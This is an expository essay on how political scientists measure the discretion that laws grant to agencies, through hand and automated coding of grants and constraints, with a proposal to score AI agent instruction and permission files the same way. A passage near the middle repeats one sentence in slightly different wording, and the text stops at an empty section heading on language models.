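# Automated text coding of delegation provisions applied to AI agent configurations

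## How discretion is measured by coding provisions

Legislatures seldom carry out their own laws. They leave an agency to settle the details because it has time and expertise that legislators lack, but the agency may settle them in a way the legislators would not have chosen. Political scientists borrow two terms from economics and call the legislature the principal and the agency the agent. The agent's discretion is the freedom that the law leaves to it. Since the 1990s, researchers have measured discretion by coding, in which trained readers label each provision of a law according to whether it grants authority or limits its use. The researchers then use a formula to turn the labels into a number. Software now does much of the reading, first with grammar rules and trained classifiers and more recently with language models. The same procedure can be applied to the files that tell an AI agent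 what it may do.

*Concepts and measures of bureaucratic constraints in European Union laws* (Franchino, Migliorati and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from the early years of the European Economic Community. Carriers were charging different rates for the same goods on the same route, depending on the goods' country of origin or destination. The Council, where the member states' ministers made the Community's laws, abolished the practice. To make inspection easier, it required a transport document with every consignment by July 1, 1961. It gave the Commission, the Community's executive, the power to postpone that deadline, provided it consulted the Council.

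The Council is the principal here and the Commission is the agent. The power to postpone is a grant, which gives the agent authority to decide or act. The duty to consult is a constraint, which limits how, when or whether the agent may use its authority. The same regulation let the Commission impose penalties on carriers that kept discriminating, but only after consulting the member states concerned, which had two months to reply. So the regulation contains two grants, each with its own consultation requirement. Researchers disagree about whether the second requirement should add anything to the score.

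An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a language model, that plans a task and carries it out with tools such as a web browser or a spreadsheet, with little human involvement. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies principal-agent theory to these systems and lists discretionary authority as one of the problems they raise. In Kolt's example, a user tells an agent to start with $100,000 and make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which platforms the agent may use or when it must ask the user for consent.

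People who run AI agents answer some of these questions in writing. An instruction file is a prose file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that the agent reads as standing orders. A line in it might let the agent update software packages without asking if all tests pass, which both grants authority and constrains it. A permission file is a structured file whose rules the agent's software enforces, typically by allowing an action, blocking it or asking the user. An agent's configuration consists of the instruction files and permission files that apply to it. A company with several hundred configured agents might want to know which of them have wide authority and few limits, or whether last month's edits widened that authority. A researcher might want to compare how much freedom different owners leave to their agents. Either could read the files one by one or score them.

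### The discretion index

The standard score comes from David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran's book *Delegating Powers* (1999), a study of how much authority the US Congress gives to the executive branch. It needs four counts for each law:

- P, the number of provisions in the law
- D, the number of those provisions that are grants
- K, the number of types of constraint that the codebook (the written definitions the coders follow) recognises
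- T, the number of those types that occur at least once in the law

The delegation ratio is D/P and the constraint ratio is T/K. The discretion score discounts the first by the second:

discretion = D/P × (1 − T/K)

A law in which 10 of 40 provisions grant authority, and which uses 3 of 12 possible types of constraint, has a delegation ratio of 0.25 and a constraint ratio of 0.25. Its score is 0.25 × (1 − 0.25), or about 0.19. Epstein and O'Halloran wrote the formula as authority minus constraints, but they first multiplied the constraint ratio by the delegation ratio, so the result is the same. The multiplication keeps the score between 0 and 1 and means that constraints reduce only the authority the law has granted. A law scores zero if it grants no authority or uses every type of constraint.

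Epstein and O'Halloran scored 257 important postwar US laws and found a mean of 0.18. The Internal Revenue Code of 1954 scored zero, although it had 71 major provisions, because Congress wrote the tax rules itself. The law that made Martin Luther King's birthday a public holiday had one provision and also scored zero. Because the score is a proportion, short laws can easily reach its extremes. It also gives every grant of authority the same weight, whether the grant covers the size of a research award or the conduct of a military draft.

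Measured discretion depends largely on what coders count as a provision and as a grant. Epstein and O'Halloran coded the legislative summaries in *Congressional Quarterly*, using rules set out in their appendix, *Coding Rules for Discretion* (1999). Each new paragraph of a summary counted as one provision. A sub-bullet counted separately if it added new substantive authority, but not if it only elaborated on the paragraph above it. A grant was any major provision that gave another governmental body "the authority to move policy away from the status quo". The appendix's examples include the right to issue subpoenas or grant waivers, the ability to enter into contracts, and loan programmes in which the agency picks the recipients or sets the amounts.

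### Twelve types of constraint

Franchino (2004), in *Delegating Powers in the European Community*, applied the theory to Europe with a new dataset of 158 major legislative acts. The Council can leave implementation to two kinds of agent, the Commission and the member states' authorities, so Franchino calculated separate ratios for each. He used 12 types of constraint, compared with Epstein and O'Halloran's 14.

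The table below lists them as they apply to member states. Most of the definitions come from the supplementary materials to *Understanding Delegation Through Machine Learning* (Anastasopoulos and Bertelli, 2019), an article on training classifiers with Franchino's data. Those materials do not define time limits, spending limits, public hearings or rule-making requirements, so the table uses the American definitions for these.

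| Type | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Time limits | The authority expires after a fixed period |
| Spending limits | The law caps what the agent may spend on an activity |
| Reporting requirements | The agent must report on the actions it has taken |
| Consultation requirements | The agent must consult others when it uses its authority |
| Public hearings | The agent must hold hearings |
| Rule-making requirements | The agent must follow set rules on how it decides |
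| Appeals procedures | The agent must justify its decisions, and those affected can appeal |
| Exemptions | The law takes certain cases out of its scope |
| Legislative action required | The Commission must approve a national measure before it takes effect |
| Legislative action possible | A national measure goes to the Commission before it takes effect |
| Executive action required | An executive body, such as the Commission, must approve the action before it takes effect |
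| Executive action possible | The Commission can overrule a national measure |

The four types at the bottom are hard to distinguish. Under the supplement's wording, a rule that the Commission must approve a national measure fits both "legislative action required" and "executive action required". A coder's choice between the two can change T, because a law with both types scores as more constrained than a law with one of them twice.

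The types of constraint also differ greatly in how often they occur. Among the 8,417 provisions into which Anastasopoulos and Bertelli divided Franchino's acts, 705 imposed rule-making requirements on member states and only one required them to hold public hearings. Both types add the same twelfth to the constraint ratio. Because some types hardly ever appear, the ratio never gets near 1. In the European data that Franchino and colleagues examined, no law used more than 7 of the 12 types, so the ratio never exceeded 0.58 and the discount never removed more than 58% of a law's delegation ratio. Adding 12 unused types to the codebook would halve every constraint ratio and raise discretion scores, even though the laws stayed the same.

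The choice of unit has a similar effect on the delegation ratio. Franchino calculated the share of grants over whole articles. Anastasopoulos and Bertelli split the articles into sub-articles and report in their supplement that grants to member states then made up 15.4% of provisions and grants to the Commission 6.3%, both lower than Franchino's figures. The finer division increased P by more than it increased D. Scores from two studies are therefore comparable only if both divide their texts in the same way.

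### Counting types or counting constraints

The transport regulation requires consultation twice, once before the Commission postpones the deadline and once before it imposes penalties. T/K records only whether a consultation requirement is present, so the second one doesn't affect it. If the Council had let the Commission impose penalties on carriers without consulting anybody, the Commission would have had more freedom but the same constraint ratio.

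Researchers who find this unacceptable count every constraint. Their ratio is C/P, where C is the total number of constraints of any type. Franchino and colleagues call T/K the constraint variation ratio and C/P the constraint frequency ratio, and they link each to a different view of what legislators do. On the "toolbox" view, legislators have a fixed set of instruments, and any instrument that appears in a law applies to the whole law. On the "design" view, legislators attach as many or as few constraints as they like to each grant.

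The two ratios can differ widely for the same law. Regulation 1316/2013 on the Connecting Europe Facility (numbered 1316/2012 by Franchino and colleagues) set up a fund for infrastructure investment. It places seven types of constraint on the Commission and uses each about once. The variation ratio is 7/12, or 0.58, but because the law is long, the frequency ratio is only 0.08. In the discretion formula, the variation ratio removes more than half of the Commission's delegated authority, while the frequency ratio removes less than a tenth.

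| Law | Agent | Constraints | T/12 | C/P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation 1316/2012, infrastructure fund | Commission | 7 types, about once each | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| Directive 2013/36, banking | National authorities | 7 types, 22 uses in 551 provisions | 0.58 | 0.04 |
| Directives 77/453 and 80/155, nurses and midwives | National authorities | 1 type, many uses | 0.08 | 0.36 to 0.38 |

The nursing and midwifery directives, by contrast, are short and full of detailed rules, such as the minimum hours of training a nurse needs before other member states will recognise the qualification. All of these rules fall under a single type.

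To see how common such disagreements are, Franchino and colleagues computed both ratios for Franchino's laws from 1958 to 1993 and for 276 major laws from 1985 to 2016 that Migliorati had coded for *Where does implementation lie* (2020). The correlation between the ratios was 0.70 for constraints on the Commission and 0.44 for constraints on national authorities. For national authorities, the ratios therefore share about a fifth of their variance (0.44² ≈ 0.19), which is little for two measures meant to capture the same thing. For the Commission, the ratios were identical in 41% of laws. Most of those laws presumably put no constraints on the Commission, which makes both ratios zero, since T/12 and C/P would otherwise match only by chance. The correlations were also weaker in the newer laws, at 0.57 for the Commission and 0.38 for national authorities, compared with 0.83 and 0.55 in the older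 set.

Franchino and colleagues prefer to measure constraints by frequency (C/P) rather than by type (T/12). One reason is that a law with hundreds of provisions will probably contain an example of many types of constraint, and each new type raises T/12 by 0.08 however long the law is. The gap between the two ratios grows with the number of provisions, with a correlation of 0.66 for national authorities and 0.59 for the Commission. They also point out that T/12 is coarse, since it can take only 13 values and took eight in their data. Wrongly coding one new type shifts T/12 by 0.08, while wrongly coding one constraint shifts C/P by 1/P, which is less than 0.08 in nine laws out of ten.

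I find this persuasive for constraints that belong to one grant, like the consultations in the transport regulation.

This is persuasive for constraints that belong to one grant, like the consultations in the transport regulation, but less so for constraints that cover a whole act. The EU's 2014 development cooperation instrument expired in 2020, which ended every power it gave the Commission. C/P would count that expiry date as one constraint among all the law's provisions, the same as a duty to consult about a single decision. Gastinger and Heldt, whose 2022 work Franchino and colleagues discuss, separate "universal" constraints, which affect the delegation as a whole, from "specific" ones tied to particular grants. That seems the better solution, although it also requires the coder to decide how far each constraint reaches.

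Franchino and colleagues treat P as the upper limit of C, which holds only if no provision contains more than one constraint. If a single provision imposes a deadline, a report and a consultation, C can exceed P, and a discretion formula that uses C/P in place of T/K could then give a negative value. Anyone who makes this substitution needs a rule for such provisions. Neither ratio accounts for how restrictive each constraint is, so a duty to report afterwards counts for as much as a duty to get approval beforehand. Franchino and colleagues considered weights and concluded that they are much harder to apply than they look.

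### Precision, recall and F1

Someone has to check the software's labels against human labels, and the obvious check is misleading. Suppose trained people read 1,000 provisions and find 60 grants. A program reads the same provisions and labels 50 as grants, 40 of them correctly.

| | Humans: grant | Humans: no grant |
|---|---|---|
| Program: grant | 40 | 10 |
| Program: no grant | 20 | 930 |

Precision is the share of the program's labels that are right: 40 out of 50, or 0.80. Recall is the share of the true grants that the program found: 40 out of 60, or 0.67. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two,

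F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which comes to 0.73 here. A harmonic mean lies closer to the lower of its two numbers than an ordinary average does, so a program cannot make up for terrible recall with perfect precision.

Accuracy is the share of all provisions that the program labeled correctly, here 970 out of 1,000, or 97%. A program that labeled nothing as a grant would still be 94% accurate, because it would be right about the 940 provisions that are not grants, but it would miss all 60 grants. When grants are rare, accuracy mostly reflects how rare they are. Precision, recall and F1 leave out the 930 provisions that the program correctly labeled as not being grants.

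In their supplement, Anastasopoulos and Bertelli report results for several standard algorithms that they ran as a baseline for their own method. A support vector machine trained to find reporting requirements on the Commission was 99.5% accurate even though it found none of the requirements in the test data (a recall of zero), because only 40 of the 8,417 provisions contained one. A naive Bayes classifier for grants to the Commission applied its label too often. It found 90% of the grants, but fewer than one in ten of its labels were right, and its F1 was 0.17.

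Franchino and colleagues follow a convention of accepting a classifier if its F1 exceeds 0.5. This is a low bar, because a classifier with precision and recall both at 0.5 misses half of the true cases, and half of the labels it assigns are wrong.

The effect of such errors on the discretion score depends on which ratio is used. In the example above, the program reports 50 grants instead of 60, which gives a delegation ratio of 0.050 instead of 0.060. Had it made 20 false labels instead of 10, it would have reported 60 grants and got the ratio right, even though its F1 would have been lower, at 0.67. False labels offset missed grants in D/P. They offset missed constraints much less reliably in T/K, because one false label can add a type that the law does not contain, while a missed constraint makes no difference as long as the program finds another of the same type. A researcher therefore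 cannot tell from F1 alone how far off the discretion score will be.

### What hand coding costs

Human labels are expensive. Under the *Coding Rules for Discretion*, two researchers coded each dataset independently, a third checked their work, and Epstein and O'Halloran themselves then went over every law a final time. All this was for 257 laws, read in summary. O'Halloran later joined a group that wanted to automate the job for US financial regulation. The group's article appeared in the journal issue edited by Mian and Rosenthal (2016), *Big Data in Political Economy*, and it put the cost of the traditional approach at thousands of hours of work by trained annotators. The publisher's description of the issue speaks of replacing ["tedious hand coding of volumes of text"]

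 with automated procedures.

The labor of hand coding also limits which laws researchers study. Franchino and Migliorati both coded only major laws, so their results may not hold for minor legislation. Franchino's dataset stops in 1993, and Anastasopoulos and Bertelli attribute how little is known about delegation in more recent years to the reliance on "labor-intensive content analysis". Vannoni, Ash and Morelli (2020), in *Measuring Discretion and Delegation in Legislative Texts*, wanted to follow US state laws through the whole twentieth century, which was too much text for a team of coders to read. Hand coding is also hard to revise. If researchers decide halfway through to merge two types of constraint or to count sub-bullets, people have to go back to the texts, whereas a program can be run again.

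Franchino, Migliorati and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying delegation and constraints in legislative texts*, have since coded more than 600,000 sentences from 9,319 European laws by machine. At one minute per sentence, a human coder would need 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work, and a second independent coder would need the same amount of time.

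## Coding statutes with grammar rules and trained classifiers

Vannoni and colleagues wrote rules for how legal English expresses a grant of authority, then used software to search a century of US state laws for sentences that matched. Anastasopoulos and Bertelli trained an algorithm on the European provisions that Franchino had already labeled, so that it could learn which words went with which label. On the usual reading of the results, both approaches find grants fairly well and constraints rather badly. It is less clear whether constraints are harder to find in general or whether the gap comes from the definitions and data these researchers used.

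### From sentence to label

The crudest method is to count modal verbs, treating "shall" as the sign of a duty and "may" as the sign of a choice. But European laws often contain sentences like "It shall apply from 23 November 2016", which imposes no duty on anyone (example from Brandsma, Blom-Hansen and colleagues, 2025, *Computational identification of regulatory statements in EU legislation*). Counting modal verbs also doesn't identify who has the duty, so it can't distinguish "The Governor shall inform the board" from "The board shall inform the Governor", which contains the same words.

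Vannoni and colleagues therefore start from grammar. They run each sentence through spaCy, a free software library whose dependency parser tags each word as a noun, a verb and so on. The parser then links each dependent word to its headword and names the relation between them. In the invented sentence "The Governor shall not appoint the commissioner", it should link "Governor" to "appoint" as its subject, "commissioner" as its object, "shall" as its auxiliary verb and "not" as its negation. If a long clause came between "Governor" and "shall", these links would stay the same, but a search for the phrase "Governor shall" would miss the sentence.

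The program then compares the parsed sentence with a set of templates that depend on short word lists. "Shall", "must" and "will" are strict modals, while "may" and "can" are permissive ones. Verbs such as "require" and "expect" count as delegation verbs, "prohibit" and "restrict" as constraint verbs, and "allow" and "authorize" as permission verbs. Vannoni and colleagues use these categories to define four types of provision.

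| Type | Patterns that match | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation | A strict modal with an active verb, or a delegation verb without a permissive modal; no negation in either case | "Governor shall act", "Governor is expected to" |
| Constraint | A negated modal (unless the verb is a delegation verb), a strict modal with a constraint verb, or a negated permission verb | "Governor shall not", "Governor shall be prohibited from", "Governor is not allowed" |
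| Permission | A permission verb, a permissive modal with an ordinary verb, or a negated constraint verb | "Governor is allowed to", "Governor may act", "Governor is not prohibited from" |
| Entitlement | An entitlement verb, a strict modal with a passive verb, or a negated delegation verb | "Governor retains the power to", "Governor shall be considered", "Governor is not obligated to" |

Negation turns a permission into a constraint, a constraint into a permission, and a delegation into an entitlement. "The Governor shall not appoint the commissioner" has a modal and a negation but no delegation verb, so it is a constraint on the Governor. Some sentences fit more than one row. For example, "shall be prohibited from" matches the constraint pattern but is also a strict modal with a passive verb, so the program presumably has to check the special verbs first.

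A "delegation" in this scheme is mostly an order, whereas Epstein and O'Halloran's coders looked for authority to move policy away from the status quo. "The Governor may postpone the deadline" gives that kind of authority, but the templates label it a permission, so it is left out of the index that Vannoni and colleagues build for governors, which counts only delegations. "The Governor shall publish the deadline" would raise the index even though it leaves the Governor hardly any choice.

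Walters and Ash (2023) faced the same difficulty in *If We Build It, Will They Legislate* when they used a parser on the session laws of all 50 US states. They counted a delegation wherever a sentence had an agency as its subject and contained language of authority. They acknowledged that a law may use "shall" and still leave the agency little discretion, and that a vague clause can hand over authority without any formal delegation. So they also measured vague wording, using terms such as "reasonable" and "feasible". After state courts had enforced limits on delegation, some measures showed a small drop in delegation, but there was some evidence of vaguer laws.

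The templates also depend on the conventions of legal drafting. Vannoni and colleagues warn that their word lists would not work well in non-legal language, where "will" often just refers to the future. An instruction file for an AI agent might contain the line "Do not push to the main branch". This is a clear constraint, but it has no modal verb and no stated subject, so none of the templates in the table would match it.

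### Comparing the rules with hand counts

Vannoni and colleagues applied their rules to Franchino's European laws and compared the machine counts for each law with the hand counts. The machine counts accounted for 44% of the variation in the hand counts for delegations (R² = 0.44, a correlation of about 0.66), but only 6% of the variation for constraints (R² = 0.06, a correlation of about 0.24).

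The program also found about twice as many delegations as the human coders, probably because the humans treated related or repeated statements as one. R² does not reflect this difference. If a program reported exactly twice the true number for every law, R² would be 1, but the delegation ratio would be twice its true value unless the count of provisions had also doubled.

Vannoni and colleagues suggest that the constraint result is so poor because coding constraints in the European data was subjective. Another possible explanation is that Franchino's 12 types are mostly procedural duties, such as reporting to or consulting somebody, while the constraint template matches prohibitions. The rules in the table would code "The Commission shall report to the Council" as a delegation because it has a strict modal and an active verb. Article 14 of Regulation 17/1962, an early European competition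 law, provides that the Commission "shall take decisions" of a certain kind "after consultation with the competent authority" of the member state. The rules would code one delegation there and no constraint, because the consultation requirement has no modal verb of its own. If this is the main problem, the R² of 0.06 reflects a mismatch between two definitions of a constraint more than any weakness in the parser.

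As a second check on delegations, Vannoni and colleagues labeled a sample by hand without seeing the program's labels, and the two sets agreed more than 80% of the time. On this sample, the program produced fewer false labels and missed fewer delegations than a count of modal verbs did.

They also compared the two methods over the whole period from 1900 to 2010. They counted the phrases "governor shall" and "governor will" in state laws and divided the total by the number of delegations the parser found. The ratio fell over time but stayed above 1. The phrase count includes "governor shall not", which is a constraint, and "governor shall be considered", which is an entitlement. The ratio alone can't show which method is right, since the parser might have missed delegations, but the hand-labeled sample suggests most of the excess came from false positives in the phrase count.

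Vannoni and colleagues then tested whether their measure reproduced findings from earlier research. Legislatures delegated more to governors of their own party, as others had found with hand-coded laws. Legislatures also wrote about 15% more legal provisions after a state introduced an independent civil service, which fits the theory that legislators write more detailed laws when they lose the power to fire officials. But delegations, constraints, permissions and entitlements all increased after these reforms, so the second result would have been much the same if the program had mixed up the four types. It is therefore weak evidence that the program can tell a grant from a constraint.

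### Learning from labeled provisions

Anastasopoulos and Bertelli trained an algorithm instead of writing templates. They used the 8,417 provisions from Franchino's 158 laws, with his labels for grants and for each type of constraint.

The *Supplementary Materials for Understanding delegation through machine learning* describe how the researchers turned the text into numbers. They removed punctuation and stop words (very common words such as "the"), reduced the remaining words to their stems, and counted how often each stem and each pair of neighbouring stems occurred in each provision. This gave 79,088 different terms. Most were rare, so the researchers applied a 99% sparsity threshold, which left only 1,278. Such a threshold normally drops every term missing from more than 99% of the texts, so with 8,417 provisions, a term would have had to occur in about 84 of them to be kept.

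Anastasopoulos and Bertelli fed these counts to gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree sorts provisions by applying a series of tests to their terms. One of the trees for grants to member states starts with the term "member state" and then branches on other terms. Boosting grows many such trees in sequence, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones, and combines them into a probability. The researchers labeled a provision as a grant if the probability that it contained one was above 50%. To keep the algorithm from ignoring rare labels, they weighted each positive example by the number of negatives divided by the number of positives. Each of the 528 grants to the Commission therefore counted as much as about 15 negatives.

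The trees reached an F1 of 0.754 for grants to the Commission and 0.730 for grants to member states. Among the four simpler algorithms, logistic regression scored highest for the Commission, at 0.704, and a random forest, which averages many separately grown trees, scored highest for member states, at 0.641.

### How much of the data went into training

Anastasopoulos and Bertelli give two accounts of how much data they used for training. In the abstract, they write that they trained their classifier "on a random sample of only 10% of hand-coded provisions". In the supplement, they describe a 90/10 split between training and testing for grants and a 70/30 split for constraints. The difference greatly affects how much hand-coding the method requires. A tenth of the data is about 840 provisions, with perhaps 53 grants to the Commission among them, while nine tenths is about 7,575 provisions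 with 475 such grants.

The scores of the simpler algorithms help to settle how the data were split, because the underlying counts can be estimated from them. For grants to the Commission, a support vector machine had a recall of 0.379, a precision of 0.917 and an accuracy of 0.954. These figures fit a test on roughly 830 provisions in which it found 22 of 58 grants and wrongly labelled two other provisions as grants. By the same calculation, the random forest appears to have found 28 of the 58 grants, and naive Bayes 52. Since 830 is about a tenth of 8,417, Anastasopoulos and Bertelli seem to have tested on 10% of the provisions and trained on the other 90%. The abstract may describe a separate exercise, or the two shares may be reversed in it. Reproducing an F1 of about 0.75 with this method would probably require labelling several thousand provisions.

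The small test set also makes the comparison between algorithms less certain. With 58 grants to find, each miss lowers a program's recall by 1.7 percentage points. The boosted trees' lead over logistic regression on Commission grants, 0.754 against 0.704, could easily be due to chance.

### Constraints with hardly any examples

Rare labels were a bigger problem for constraints because Anastasopoulos and Bertelli trained a separate classifier for each type of constraint. Franchino's data contain 1,296 grants to member states but fewer than a hundred examples of most types of constraint on them.

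| Constraint on member states | Examples in 8,417 provisions |
|---|---|
| Rule-making requirements | 705 |
| Time limits | 89 |
| Consultation requirements | 63 |
| Reporting requirements | 39 |
| Appeals procedures | 35 |
| Spending limits | 33 |
| Exemptions | 23 |
| Executive action required | 19 |
| Legislative action required | 12 |
| Executive action possible | 11 |
| Public hearings | 1 |
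| Legislative action possible | 1 |

A single example cannot be used for both training and testing, so some types of constraint got no classifier. Anastasopoulos and Bertelli built eight classifiers for constraints on member states and eight for constraints on the Commission. They still divided the number of types they found by 12, so the machine-coded constraint ratio cannot exceed 8/12, or 0.67. They argue that leaving out these rare types makes little difference. That seems right for these laws, none of which used more than seven types, but it might not hold for others.

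Even provision types with enough examples to train a classifier often had too few to test it properly. The data contain 25 time limits on the Commission, for example. The support vector machine's scores for this type (accuracy of 0.999, with precision and recall both at 0.5) are consistent with a test set containing only two of them. The classifier would have found one, missed the other and added one false label. With only two examples, one more or one fewer correct detection would have changed recall to 1 or 0.

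### Testing the classifiers on newer laws

In the 2023 article that compares the two constraint ratios, Franchino and colleagues also evaluated these 16 constraint classifiers. By their standard of an F1 above 0.5, five perform well, three for the Commission and two for national authorities. Three are middling at best, and the other eight are poor.

Another reason they give, besides the shortage of examples, is that provisions of different types can be worded almost identically. A provision that requires another body to approve a decision is legally distinct from one that only allows that body to overrule it, but the wording hardly differs. Rule-making requirements have the opposite problem, because provisions of the same type share little vocabulary. A rule about training nurses, for example, has few words in common with a rule about customs forms.

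Franchino and colleagues also note that European laws regulate two kinds of agent, often in the same sentence. One paragraph of Article 14 of Regulation 17/1962 has the Commission take decisions after consulting a national authority. Another has the member states take measures after consulting the Commission. Both mention the Commission, member states and consultation, so their counts of individual words are very similar, but the first constrains the Commission and the second the member states. A parser could distinguish them by their grammatical subjects.

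A classifier can work even for a rare type of constraint. The data contain only 22 examples of the requirement for public hearings before the Commission acts, but the classifier for this requirement found every example in the test set, and about 7 in 10 of its labels were right. Legislators word the requirement in much the same way each time and differently from other constraints, and they almost never impose it on member states.

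Franchino and colleagues adapted the grammar-rule approach to European law. They use spaCy's parser and add two trained models. The first finds mentions of the Commission, EU agencies, member states and national authorities. The second sorts verbs into groups. The group for information verbs, such as "inform" and "consult", fills the gap in the older templates, so "The Commission shall inform the Member States" now counts as a constraint, while "the Commission shall" followed by an ordinary verb such as "apply" still counts as a grant.

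They tested this method and the older classifiers on Migliorati's newer set of hand-coded laws. For each law, they compared the total number of constraints each method found with the hand count.

| Correlation with hand counts | National authorities | Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Word-count classifiers | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Syntax-based rules | 0.64 | 0.47 |

The syntax-based rules did clearly better, although even their higher correlation leaves more than half of the variation unexplained (0.64² ≈ 0.41). The classifiers' result for national authorities is worse than it looks, because longer laws tend to contain more constraints. In the hand-coded data from both periods, the number of constraints on national authorities has a correlation of 0.44 with the number of provisions, so a program that simply counted provisions, without regard to their content, would have done almost as well as the classifiers.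 For the Commission, the correlation with the number of provisions is only 0.16, so the classifiers' 0.30 is a real but modest improvement.

The test somewhat disadvantaged the classifiers. Anastasopoulos and Bertelli had trained them on laws from before 1994 and designed them to detect whether a law contained a given type of constraint, not to count every constraint. Migliorati, who hand-coded the newer laws, also helped write the syntax-based rules. Franchino and colleagues think the age of the training data matters, because the classifiers' predictions correlate more strongly with those of the syntax-based rules than with the hand counts. Retraining on recent laws might narrow the gap.

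The new rules also systematically overcount constraints, especially those on member states. After 2005, their counts of constraints on member states rise while the hand counts stay fairly flat. Franchino and colleagues suspect that the error comes from sentences that begin "Member States shall", which the human coders counted as constraints only when detailed rules followed. How much detail is enough depends on the policy area, and Franchino and colleagues concede that general grammar rules can't capture that distinction.

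### Rules against transformers

Franchino and colleagues ran their extraction rules on the 600,000 sentences from EU laws. In their 2026 article, they report that the rules agreed very well with human annotators and outperformed fine-tuned transformer models, a much stronger kind of classifier than earlier ones. A transformer is a neural network that represents each word based on the words around it. Developers first train it on large amounts of general text, and researchers can then fine-tune it on a few thousand labeled examples.

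One of these models was DistilBERT, a smaller and faster version of Google's BERT. Franchino, Migliorati and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned it on 3,000 sentences that experts had labeled with 14 categories, and they report the results in *Model card for eu-delegation-constraints-distilbert*. The categories cover grants, constraints and "soft obligations" for each of four actors, plus agenda-setting powers. They trained the model on four fifths of the sentences, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until every fifth had served as the test set. Precision averaged 0.884, recall 0.869 and F1 0.872.

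The rules could beat DistilBERT's F1 by at most 13 points. That F1 is also well above the 0.75 that Anastasopoulos and Bertelli achieved for grants, but the two scores are only loosely comparable because DistilBERT classified single sentences, while the older model classified sub-articles, which can contain several sentences on different subjects. The card's results cover 13 labels, and an average over them can hide poor performance on a few.

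Brandsma and colleagues got the opposite result on similar texts. To find sentences in EU laws that place a duty on a specific actor, they collected about 600,000 candidates containing "shall" or "must". Their parser rules look for a verb linked to both one of these modals and an agent noun, which names someone or something that can act. They identified agent nouns using the parser's tags for proper names and ConceptNet, a public database of words and their relations. For the method they compared with these rules, they used LEGAL-BERT, a transformer trained on legal texts, to turn each sentence into a list of numbers. They then fed these lists to the same kind of boosted trees that Anastasopoulos and Bertelli had used on word counts.

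Two experts labeled about 7,200 sentences between them. The researchers used 80% of these to train the trees and tested both methods on the remaining 20%.

| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parser rules | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| LEGAL-BERT with boosted trees | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The last three columns are for sentences that do impose a duty. The rules applied this label less often and were right more often when they did. They had done better on the 100 sentences that Brandsma and colleagues studied while writing them, getting 88 right. The fall from 88% to 80% is a reminder that people can overfit rules to their examples just as an algorithm can, so a fair comparison of rules and transformers needs sentences that the rule writers had not seen.

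The two methods failed on different sentences. The parser rules missed "It shall inform the Council of any difficulties", because "it" is not an agent noun, and "The ISSB shall monitor and review", because neither the parser nor ConceptNet recognised the abbreviation for the International Sustainability Standards Board. The LEGAL-BERT classifier usually handled such cases. But it wrongly found a duty in a sentence saying that "the data exchange shall comply" with a technical document, where the parser rules correctly found none because a data exchange is a process and has no duties. Brandsma and colleagues suggest using the rules wherever they find an actor and the classifier everywhere else.

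Vannoni and colleagues expected pronouns to be a minor issue. They tried software that works out what a pronoun refers to, found in samples that it made no difference to their measures of delegation, and left it out. They were looking for only one office, the governor, under a single name. Franchino and colleagues trained a model to recognise four kinds of institution, while Brandsma and colleagues had to recognise anyone on whom an EU law might place a duty. Rules seem to work best when researchers know in advance which actors they are looking for, which could explain why rules did better than trained classifiers in one study and slightly worse in the other.

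Trained classifiers have trouble with unfamiliar names too. Bussing, Lerner and Spell (2022), in *Using Deep and Active Learning Classifiers to Identify Congressional Delegation*, trained a neural network on sections of US bills. At first it often mislabeled sections about the Attorney General, because every other cabinet member in the training data had the title "Secretary". They addressed this with active learning, in which the program picks out the sections whose predicted probability is closest to 50%, people label those, and the researchers train the network again. Bussing and colleagues doubt that grammar rules will keep up with the language of Congress, since nobody can predict which odd cases will turn up. But people can extend a list of names as easily as they can label more examples, if somebody notices the errors.

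### Are constraints harder to code than grants?

The evidence that constraints are harder to code than delegations comes mainly from two results. The rules of Vannoni and colleagues had an R² of 0.44 for delegations and 0.06 for constraints. The boosted trees scored 0.75 and 0.73 for grants, while only 5 of the 16 constraint classifiers scored above 0.5. The first result is probably due in large part to the mismatch in definitions. After Franchino and colleagues wrote templates for procedural duties, their counts of constraints on national authorities correlated at 0.64 with the hand counts. That is close to the 0.66 that Vannoni and colleagues achieved for delegations, though on a different set of laws.

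The second result compares one broad label with many narrow ones. All grants to the Commission share a label, while constraints on the Commission are split among a dozen types, and a constraint assigned to the wrong type counts as an error. The table below gives F1 scores for the simpler algorithms that Anastasopoulos and Bertelli ran as a baseline. It covers grants to the Commission and two types of constraint, with the number of examples in brackets. "Executive action possible" means, roughly, that another executive body can overrule the decision.

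| Algorithm | Grants to the Commission (528) | Executive action possible, Commission (244) | Rule-making requirements, member states (705) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.704 | 0.753 | 0.296 |
| Random forest | 0.622 | 0.667 | 0.265 |
| Support vector machine | 0.537 | 0.618 | 0.271 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.173 | 0.068 | 0.300 |

Three of the four algorithms coded "executive action possible" better than grants, even though it had fewer than half as many examples. None scored above 0.3 on rule-making requirements, which had the most examples of the three categories. So neither being a constraint nor being rare is enough to make a provision hard to code. Consistent wording seems to matter more. Even a simple algorithm can find a constraint that legislators express in a stock phrase, but 705 examples don't help much with a category that covers subjects as varied as nurses' training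 and accounting standards.

The total number of constraints is about as easy to estimate as the number of grants if the definitions fit, but sorting constraints into 12 types is much harder. The standard discretion score depends on that sorting because its constraint ratio counts how many of those types occur at least once in a law.

Small error rates can produce many false reports if a program reports a constraint type whenever its classifier finds that type in at least one provision of a law. Suppose the classifier wrongly applies the label to 1% of the provisions that lack the type, and its errors are independent. In a law with 50 provisions and no constraint of that type, the chance of at least one false label is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. With 500 provisions it is over 99%, so the program would report the type in nearly every law that long, whether or not it was there. To keep the risk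 below 10% in a law of 500 provisions, the classifier could mislabel only about one provision in 4,700.

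## Coding legal delegation with language models

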